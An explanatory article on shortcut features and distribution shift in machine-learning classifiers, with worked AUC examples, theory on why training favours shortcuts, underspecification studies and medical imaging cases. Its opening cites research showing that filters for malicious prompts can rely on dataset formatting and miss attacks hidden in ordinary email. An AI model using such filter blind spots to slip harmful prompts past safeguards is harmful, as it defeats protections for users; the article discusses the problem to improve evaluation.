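# Shortcut features in classifiers: why high test accuracy can fail under distribution shift, and how to test for it

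## What are a shortcut and a distribution shift?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or pneumonia and no pneumonia. Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples, and what they learn can differ from what their developers intended. For example, a developer might train a filter for malicious prompts (inputs that try to get a language model to produce harmful material or ignore its instructions) on several public datasets, one containing only attacks and another only office email. The filter can do very well on these datasets by learning to recognise the formatting of the attack dataset instead of malicious content. It may then classify an attack inside an office email as harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that research filters of this kind rely partly on such cues, and *False Sense of Security* (Wang,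 Wei and colleagues, 2025) traced similar cues to trigger words and instruction-like phrasing.

Formatting is a shortcut here, and the move from the pooled datasets to real traffic is a distribution shift. The way people score classifiers explains why the developer might notice neither.

### Scores, thresholds and the random split

A classifier usually first computes a score, a number that is higher the more the input resembles the class of interest. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier labels inputs that score at or above it "malicious" and all others "benign".

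To estimate how often the classifier will be right, the developer shuffles the labelled pool and divides it in two. The classifier learns from the larger part, the training set, and then labels the rest, the test set, which was not used in training. The share it labels correctly is the offline accuracy. Because this is a random split, both parts come from the same process and contain the same datasets in roughly the same proportions. Researchers call such a test in-distribution, or i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

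Suppose the test set has ten prompts. Four are malicious and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Six are benign and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags three of the four malicious prompts and one benign prompt. It labels eight of the ten prompts correctly, so accuracy is 80 percent. The false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the filter flags, is one in six, or about 17 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves accuracy at 80 percent, but the filter now flags no benign prompts and misses half the malicious ones.

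AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The attack at 0.60 scores below the benign prompt at 0.70, and the attack at 0.30 scores below the benign prompts at 0.70 and 0.40. The other 21 pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Fomin measured an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 on datasets the filter was not trained on, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4 percent to 8.8 percent.

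These measures depend only on scores and labels. If one filter relies on formatting and another relies on intent, but both rank the ten prompts in the same order, the measures will be the same for both.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it using the joint distribution of input x and label y, which describes how often each input occurs together with each label. If P is the joint distribution for the training data and Q is the one for the later data, a shift occurs whenever P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). Earlier work had used at least six names for the idea, including "concept drift" and "fracture points", and some published definitions of covariate shift contradicted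 each other.

The joint distribution P(x, y) equals both P(y | x) P(x) and P(x | y) P(y). Each standard type of shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other fixed.

Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The images look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

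Label shift, called prior probability shift in older papers, changes P(y) but not P(x | y). The ten-prompt test set was 40 percent malicious. If real traffic is 1 percent malicious, but attacks and harmless prompts each look the same as before, the filter still catches three-quarters of the attacks and flags a sixth of the harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5, and its AUC does not change. But the share of flagged prompts that are malicious falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

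Concept shift changes P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same, so the correct label for the same input changes. For example, diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over time, and Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects this type of shift with classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference.

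Moreno-Torres and colleagues also distinguish the types of shift by cause and effect. They use the term covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift applies to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

A classifier can handle a distribution shift only if something stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if shifts could be arbitrary, all cats might become dogs overnight with no change in the pictures, and no classifier could handle that. Work on shortcuts usually assumes that one part of the input keeps its relation to the label and another part does not.

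### The core part and the shortcut part

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, write this assumption in symbols. They split the input into a core part c and another part s, so x = (c, s). The core part keeps the same distribution given the label, P(c | y) = Q(c | y), which means that malicious requests are for the same sorts of thing as before, and so are harmless ones. The other part's distribution changes, P(s | y) ≠ Q(s | y), which means that the formatting that used to go with attacks now does so less or not at all.

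A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to what the label means and keeps the same relation to the label in new settings. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of what the label means, so its relation to the label can weaken or reverse in other data.

Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are attacks, and two rules classify them. One rule labels a prompt malicious if it uses a certain template. The other classifies each prompt by what it requests and is right 90% of the time.

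| Data | Attacks with the template | Harmless prompts with the template | Accuracy, template rule | Accuracy, request rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% | 90% |
| Later, relation gone | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% | 90% |
| Later, relation reversed | 25 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 5% | 90% |

In all three rows, 500 prompts are attacks and 500 prompts use the template. Someone who monitored only the shares of attacks and templated prompts would see no change, even though one rule's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 5 percent.

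This shift does not fit neatly into any of the standard types. If the request fully determines the label, P(y | c, s) stays the same and the shift is formally covariate shift, because only the combinations of request and template are new. For a rule that uses only the template, the shift is closer to concept shift, since P(y | s) has reversed. If the request leaves some doubt about the label, P(y | c, s) changes as well. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a type that fits better, in which the joint distribution of the label and one part of the features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given both stays the same. The joint distribution can change because the feature becomes more or less common or because the label's dependence on it changes, and the table shows only the second kind of change.

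Dive into Deep Learning describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. The textbook reasonably calls this extreme covariate shift, but the standard term can hide the problem that youth was correlated with health in the samples and would not have helped distinguish sick older men from healthy ones.

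Changing how an irrelevant feature relates to the label can reduce accuracy far more than changing how often the feature's values appear. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared the two shifts in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained six networks to tell men from women in a large collection of face photographs, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the networks trained on black and blond hair and were tested only on brown and grey hair, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 87.8 percent. When hair colour went with gender during training and the pairing changed in the test, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 percent. That is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the networks relied on hair colour and so predicted the wrong gender when the pairing changed.

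The gap was narrower on coloured handwritten digits. New colours alone cut average accuracy from 93.9 to 37.9 percent, which shows that a change in frequency can also greatly reduce accuracy, but a changed pairing cut it from 97.6 to 0.3 percent. The splits are artificial and extreme, so the order of the drops is more informative than their size.

Template formatting is an example of non-semantic structure, which consists of regularities of form, recording or origin that are unrelated to what the label means, such as layout, file compression or the make of a scanner. Shortcuts can also be meaningful features. The grass behind a cow is meaningful, though it isn't part of what "cow" means, and it can serve as a shortcut just as well as a scanner mark. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, therefore defines spurious correlations too narrowly, as features that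 correlate with the target but have "no semantic meaning".

### Which rules survive which test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under "more challenging testing conditions", such as real-world use. They call the cue that the rule relies on a shortcut feature. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces such a rule.

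Their toy example is a set of small images, each containing a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Many rules fail even on the training images. For example, "star whenever there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Some rules classify the training images correctly but fail on new images from the same generator, which means they overfit.

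A network could classify both the training images and the in-distribution test images correctly using any of at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. Because the test images come from the same process as the training images, the test score can't be used to determine which rule the network learned. That requires out-of-distribution images, which come from a different process. Geirhos and colleagues let either shape appear anywhere in the image, so the intended rule, shape, would still have worked. Their three-layer network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

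An out-of-distribution test rules out only the shortcuts that it disturbs. Varying the size of the shapes makes a classifier that counts pixels fail, but does not affect one that relies on location. The shortcuts a model can learn also depend on its design. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the location shortcut because it is largely insensitive to position.

The in-distribution test can also mislead a developer who only wants to pick the best of several models. In the face experiment by Hu and colleagues, Vgg11 had the lowest in-distribution accuracy of the six networks but ranked second when the pairing of hair colour and gender changed.

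### Overfitting, noise and leakage

In any finite sample, some irrelevant feature will correlate with the label by chance, and a classifier that relies on it has overfitted. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that a new sample corrects. More data reduces this kind of error, and a random split catches it because chance correlations in the training set seldom recur in the test set. But more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcut opportunities persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

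Data leakage is a more closely related problem. In the narrow sense, it means training a classifier on information that it won't have when it makes predictions. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiled reviews from 17 fields in which leakage affected 294 papers. One study predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. Another had observations of the same patient in both the training and the test set. The inflated scores go away if the drug data is removed in the first study and each patient is kept in only one set in the second.

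Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, for any spurious relationship that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. They include the case of a pneumonia classifier that failed at a new hospital because hospitals produce their images differently. By that definition, many shortcuts are leakage. The narrower sense is more useful for testing, because a cleaner split exposes leaked information but not a shortcut.

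| What the classifier relies on | Training data | Clean test, same source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns | works | fails | fails |
| Leaked information | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | can fail |
| Core feature | works | works | works |

### Spurious for which use?

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended task, so the data alone can't identify one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, both in the world and in the photographs, and the survey calls such a correlation world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how the pictures were gathered. Relying on the signature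 is hard to justify under any reading of the task. Water is a shortcut if the developer wants birds sorted by their bodies, but it is the relevant evidence if the goal is to sort them by habitat, in which case the body is a distraction.

Statisticians apply a stricter test, calling a correlation spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang show that such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Someone could still use a light meter to forecast tides fairly well, and this would keep working as long as the moon continued to affect both.

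Machine learning researchers seldom use the causal test. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common standard, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data, but these papers rarely specified which data. The standard is meaningless unless the data are specified, because for any correlation one can construct a distribution in which it fails. For example, a background cue may well generalise to photographs from another city but not to photographs from another continent.

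Before calling a feature a shortcut, we need to state what the category means and where the classifier will run. A camera that counts cows on one dairy farm can use the grass as a clue. The same reliance is harmful on a beach, where Geirhos and colleagues report that networks misclassify cows. Even on the farm, grass can only add to the evidence from the animal. Another network they describe labelled a lush hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep".

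## Why does training pick up a shortcut, and why does the test set not show it?

Training adjusts a classifier until it makes few errors on the collected data. If a shortcut predicts the label in those data better than the core feature does, a classifier that uses the shortcut will make fewer errors, both in training and on a test set from the same pool. Li (2026) works this out exactly for a classifier with two features in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*.

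### A model with two features

In Li's model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature Z and the shortcut S also take the values +1 and −1. Z agrees with the label with probability (1 + g)/2, and S agrees with probability (1 + r)/2. The numbers g and r are the features' correlations with the label. A correlation of 1 means the feature always agrees with the label, 0 means it agrees half the time, and −1 means it always disagrees. Z and S make errors independently of each other.

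The core feature has the same g everywhere, but r varies between sources. When a developer pools several sources, only the average r affects training. For example, two equally large hospitals with r = 1 and r = 0.6 give an average of 0.80.

Now compare a core rule, which always predicts Z, with a shortcut rule, which always predicts S. The core rule is wrong with probability (1 − g)/2 and the shortcut rule with probability (1 − r)/2. The shortcut rule therefore has the lower training error exactly when r is greater than g. In a new setting the shortcut has some other correlation, r′, and the shortcut rule's error exceeds the core rule's by

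(1 − r′)/2 − (1 − g)/2 = (g − r′)/2.

This is positive only if r′ is below g, so choosing the shortcut does harm only in those settings. If r′ is below zero, the shortcut rule does worse than guessing.

Li's worked values are g = 0.55 and an average training r of 0.80. Out of 10,000 training examples, we would then expect these counts:

| | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut disagrees |
|---|---|---|
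| Core feature agrees with label | 6,975 | 775 |
| Core feature disagrees | 2,025 | 225 |

The core rule gets 7,750 examples right (77.5 percent), and the shortcut rule gets 9,000 right (90 percent). They differ on 2,800 examples, and the shortcut rule is right on 2,025 of those. No classifier that sees only Z and S can beat 90 percent on average here, so the shortcut rule is the best possible solution to this training problem.

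Li also analysed logistic regression, because real training does not choose between two ready-made rules. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and predicts the sign of the sum. When Z and S disagree, the feature with the larger weight decides the prediction. Li proved that, with a standard penalty on large weights (ridge regularisation), the shortcut gets a larger weight than the core feature exactly when r is greater than g, however strong the penalty is.

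Since a random split keeps r the same, a developer who compared the two rules on held-out data would see 90 percent against 77.5 percent and discard the core rule. Whether that is a mistake depends on where the classifier goes next:

| Setting | Correlation of the shortcut | Shortcut rule | Core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and any random split | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| New setting, slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
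| New setting, weaker than the core feature | 0.40 | 70% | 77.5% |
| New setting, reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

Li simulated the settings with 0.70 and −0.30, and the row for 0.40 follows from the same formula. The simulations trained logistic regression 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes, from 20 to 600 examples. The same trained classifiers remained more accurate than the core rule in the 0.70 setting, but their error moved towards 65 percent in the −0.30 setting.

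### Attraction, reliance and failure

A classifier can give a shortcut some weight without ever making a mistake because of it. Li shows this with a perfect core feature (g = 1), where logistic regression still gives the shortcut a positive weight whenever r is above zero. This happens because the loss, which training minimises, keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side, even after the prediction is right. A feature that usually agrees with the label usually pushes the score that way.

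But the core feature keeps the larger weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for Z and 1 for S. The score is 3 in the correct direction when the features agree and 1 when they disagree. If the shortcut reverses in a new setting, most scores fall from 3 to 1, so the classifier is less confident, but every prediction is still correct.

The model therefore separates attraction, reliance and failure, which people often treat as one thing. Attraction means that training gives the shortcut some weight. When the core feature is perfect, any positive r is enough for this. Reliance means that the shortcut decides the prediction when the features disagree, which requires r to exceed g. Failure means that the classifier does worse than the core rule in a new setting, which requires both reliance and an r′ below g.

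A classifier that gives weight to a scanner mark may still work at the next hospital. But a good result there would not show that it relies on signs of the disease, because the shortcut rule scored 85 percent where r′ was 0.70. Li's thresholds are exact only for two binary features with independent errors, but the distinction between the three does not depend on those thresholds.

### Why a perfect core feature is not enough

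Li's reassuring result for a perfect core feature does not match how real networks behave. They misclassify cows on beaches even though a cow's shape is enough to identify it. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) try to explain this by studying tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in every setting. The shortcut takes only two values in training, is independent of the core feature within each class, and reaches the classifier as a separate input.

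The simplest such task has four kinds of picture: cows on grass, camels on sand, and a minority of cows on sand and camels on grass. If we represent each picture by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, the data form the four corners of a rectangle. A max-margin classifier draws the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The boundary's position depends on where the points are, not on how many pictures lie at each point. Here the classifier separates the animals and gives the background no weight, even if 99 percent of the cows stand on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why trained classifiers use the background anyway.

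The first is geometric. Real cows are spread over many points, and a larger collection contains more unusual animals that lie close to the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate handwritten digits with a fixed margin as the number of training images grows. They found the same with small photographs of objects. They did not prove why, but suspect that larger samples include harder examples.

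In most of the training data, the majority, the background fits the usual pattern. In the rest, the minority, it does not. Separating all the animals by shape takes large weights. The classifier can use smaller weights if it relies on the background for most of the majority and makes the shape weights just large enough for the minority. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that achieve the margin, so it uses the background this way.

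Nagarajan and colleagues bound the resulting background weight. Let q be the size of the shape weights needed to classify the minority alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the data. If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and the required margin is 1, the background weight lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. If q is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If there is no correlation, the minority is as large as the majority, q is close to 1, and the upper bound keeps the background weight close to zero.

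The second reason is statistical, and it arises even in the four-corner task. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. Suppose the background fits the pattern in a share p of the pictures. At the first step all pictures count about equally, and if both features have the same scale, the background weight receives a push 2p − 1 times as large as the animal weight's. With p = 0.9, that is 80 percent as large. (The quantity 2p − 1 is Li's r.)

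Later steps could remove the background weight, since the best boundary does not need it. But the steps shrink as the classifier gets more pictures right. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution, relative to the animal's, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it would require squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. A stronger correlation makes the decline even slower.

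They tested this separately from the geometric effect. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a shortcut that matched the label in one copy and opposed it in the other. The two copies together formed the first training set. For the second, they duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry was the same in both sets. The networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to a change in the shortcut than those trained on the balanced set, both on digits and on photographs.

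A correlation can also be hard to see. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and species. When they tinted all the test images green, a network's accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the species and part of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures or comparing how many cats and dogs had each tint.

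### Simple features and easily extracted features

In Nagarajan's tasks, a straight boundary can separate the classes using the core feature alone. In most real tasks, the core feature is harder to compute than the shortcut. A filter can detect a fixed template from a few words, but it has to interpret the whole prompt to work out what the user is requesting. Several experiments have measured how much this difference in difficulty matters.

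Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had the digit 0 above a car, and the other had the digit 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the test images, the networks' scores hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the scores became random with respect to the label. The networks were able to learn the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

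This tendency to learn the simplest rule that works is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs. In one artificial dataset, a feature that needed a single straight cut predicted the label 95 percent of the time, while several features with more complicated boundaries predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on these data scored about 95 percent on the test set. Shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50 percent, so they had learned nothing useful from the perfect features. The same kinds of network reached 100 percent when trained without the simple feature. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not help.

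A classifier like this fails with little warning. In the experiments where each feature perfectly predicted the label, the networks were just as confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one as when all of them agreed. Shah and colleagues point out that a monitor that flags unusual confidence scores could therefore miss the shift.

One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). With the usual classification loss, an example has less influence on the next training step when the classifier is less wrong about it. This influence is 0.5 for a score of 0 and about 0.05 for a score of 3 in the correct direction. Once a quickly learned feature has raised most scores to 3, those examples have only a tenth of their original influence, so the classifier can learn little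 from them about features that take longer to learn. Generative classifiers, which model the whole input instead of only predicting the label, may avoid this problem.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with points in a plane. Two classes formed interlocking curves, and a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes apart very slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the training points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two features, that strengthening one feature reduces how much the network learns from the other.

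These experiments vary how hard a feature is to learn, but in real data a shortcut can also be a better or worse predictor than the core feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies both a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper compares each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Some use of a less predictive feature can be correct, so the paper counts only use beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias.

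In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, the core feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. When they made the shortcut 64 times as large in the input, networks relied on it too much, even though it matched the label only 85 percent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. They also tested images in which the core feature was the colour of a square and the shortcut was the colour of an enlarged circle. An image network again relied too much on the circle, even when its colour matched the label less often than the square's did. This may help explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

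The same pattern appeared in an experiment with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird matched the label 99 percent of the time. As the correlation between background and label increased, accuracy on birds whose background usually went with the other label fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Covering part of the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

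Purely linear models had almost no shortcut bias in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues proved a version of this for simplified networks. But Li's classifier and the ones in Nagarajan's proofs are also linear, and they still use shortcuts because of correlations in the data, not because of availability. The two causes also interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

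### Equal test scores, different classifiers

With Li's values of g and r, every well-trained classifier will use the shortcut, because that gives the fewest errors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. If it were the only kind of failure, two classifiers trained in the same way would have the same defects.

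When several rules do equally well on held-out data, the random seed can determine which one the classifier learns. The seed is a number that fixes arbitrary details of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. To find out whether such classifiers differ in other ways, they used stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not measure.

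In their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. The training data was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so by this measure they were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about ten points apart.

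Choosing the copy with the best test score would not have helped, because the correlation among these 50 networks between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on each kind of corrupted image was too weak to distinguish from zero. Hu and colleagues note that some studies of many different models do find that those with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on new data. The spread was only 0.3 points on brightened images, but about twice the ordinary spread on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions.

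Pixelation tests robustness in general, but D'Amour and colleagues also measured a specific shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had learned a much stronger link between gender and occupation than others, even though the training data and procedure were the same.

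They found similar variation in ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which they describe as designed for real-world use. The copies' AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was larger than the sample sizes would explain.

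Newer and larger systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-transcription model six times, changing only the random seed. The task is transcription, not classification, but the test is the same. The share of words transcribed wrongly differed between runs by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the audiobook collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The run that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

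A stress test result therefore applies to a particular trained classifier, not to the method that produced it. If a developer retrains a classifier that passed, even on the same data, the new version needs to be tested again. Variation between seeds also makes comparisons between methods less certain. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that, once this variation is included, researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

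### What more data can change

Collecting more data from the same sources does not change r, and in Li's example it makes the choice of the shortcut more certain. Li proved that a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training examples will choose the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(r − g)²/8). With r − g = 0.25, that is at least 54 percent for 100 examples and more than 99 percent for 600.

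A larger test set does not reveal the shortcut either. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 test examples narrows the margin of error around the shortcut rule's 90 percent accuracy from about 1.9 percentage points to about 0.2. But that estimate only applies where r is 0.80, so the developer still doesn't know the accuracy where r is −0.30.

More data from the same sources can help when the core feature is the better predictor and the classifier uses the shortcut only because it is simpler. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to transmit all the training labels in as few bits as possible. They must first describe a rule, and then pay a further cost for each example, which is higher when the rule predicts the label poorly. The total cost of a rule is

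description cost + number of examples × average cost per example.

A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe, so for a small dataset it gives the shortest total description of the rule and the labels. If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, its total becomes shorter after 20,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts the training labels better, as in Li's example, the core rule's total stays longer however many examples are added.

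Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell small digits from large ones, and colour was a simpler but unreliable cue. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted this switch closely matched the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976 across variants of the task, including some with a different cue. The match may not extend to all networks, since those trained by Shah and colleagues kept using a feature that was right 95 percent of the time even though they had enough data to learn features that were always right.

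More data of the same kind also does not reliably make training runs agree. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, the gap in how the system treated different groups of speakers varied 1.37 times as much between seeds. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not remove it.

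Data from a different source can change r. Suppose a developer in Li's example adds a new source as large as the existing pool, where r is only 0.10. The average r falls to 0.45, which is below g, so training now selects the core rule. The developer would see accuracy on a random split drop from 90 to 77.5 percent, even though the new classifier is much safer where the shortcut reverses.

This works only if the classifier cannot identify which source an example comes from. If it can, for example from a scanner mark, it can follow the shortcut on the old pool and the core feature on the new source. It would then be right on 90 percent of the old half and 77.5 percent of the new half, or 83.75 percent overall, which beats the core rule on any random split. Such a classifier has no sound basis for choosing between the two features on examples from a third source.

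Marty and colleagues predict that enough data will push a learner towards this kind of rule, because the gains from slightly better predictions eventually outweigh the longer description that a complicated rule needs. They tested this by adding small watermarks to the digit images, using a different set of patterns for each source. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but only a network that had memorised many patterns could use them. As the training set grew, the networks at first relied more on the digit's shape. With still more data from the same sources, they switched to the watermarks.

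## What have medical classifiers been found to read instead of disease?

A classifier that can tell which hospital an image came from can use that to predict a disease if the disease is more common at one hospital than another. Researchers have found classifiers doing this with chest X-rays, and have found similar hospital signatures in microscope slides. Other classifiers responded to traces of the care patients had received, and some meant to detect a gene mutation relied on a different property of the tumour. Most of these were research models, but two were commercial products.

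### Hospitals with different pneumonia rates

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network for research on chest X-rays from two US hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In a simulated screening task, its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

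Of the X-rays from the two training hospitals, 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent at the NIH were labeled "pneumonia". Zech and colleagues therefore tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule had an AUC of 0.861.

The rule did so well because it correctly ranks every pair in which the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, and these make up about 74 percent of the pairs in the test set. In just under 25 percent of pairs, both X-rays are from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. Together these give a score of roughly 0.86.

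A network can easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 percent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average, in a sample of NIH X-rays. The researchers suggest that differences in image processing or compression could be responsible.

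Knowing the hospital does not help a network rank two patients from the same hospital. The pooled network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals recognised pneumonia there about as well, with AUCs of 0.802 and 0.750. So the pooled network's score of 0.931 came largely from combining two very different hospitals.

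The drop to 0.815 in Indiana does not by itself show that the shortcut did harm. The networks trained on a single hospital scored even lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756, though all these estimates are imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

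| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about equally well in both tests. The more the rates differed, the better it did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five networks by their internal scores would have picked the one that did worst at the new hospital.

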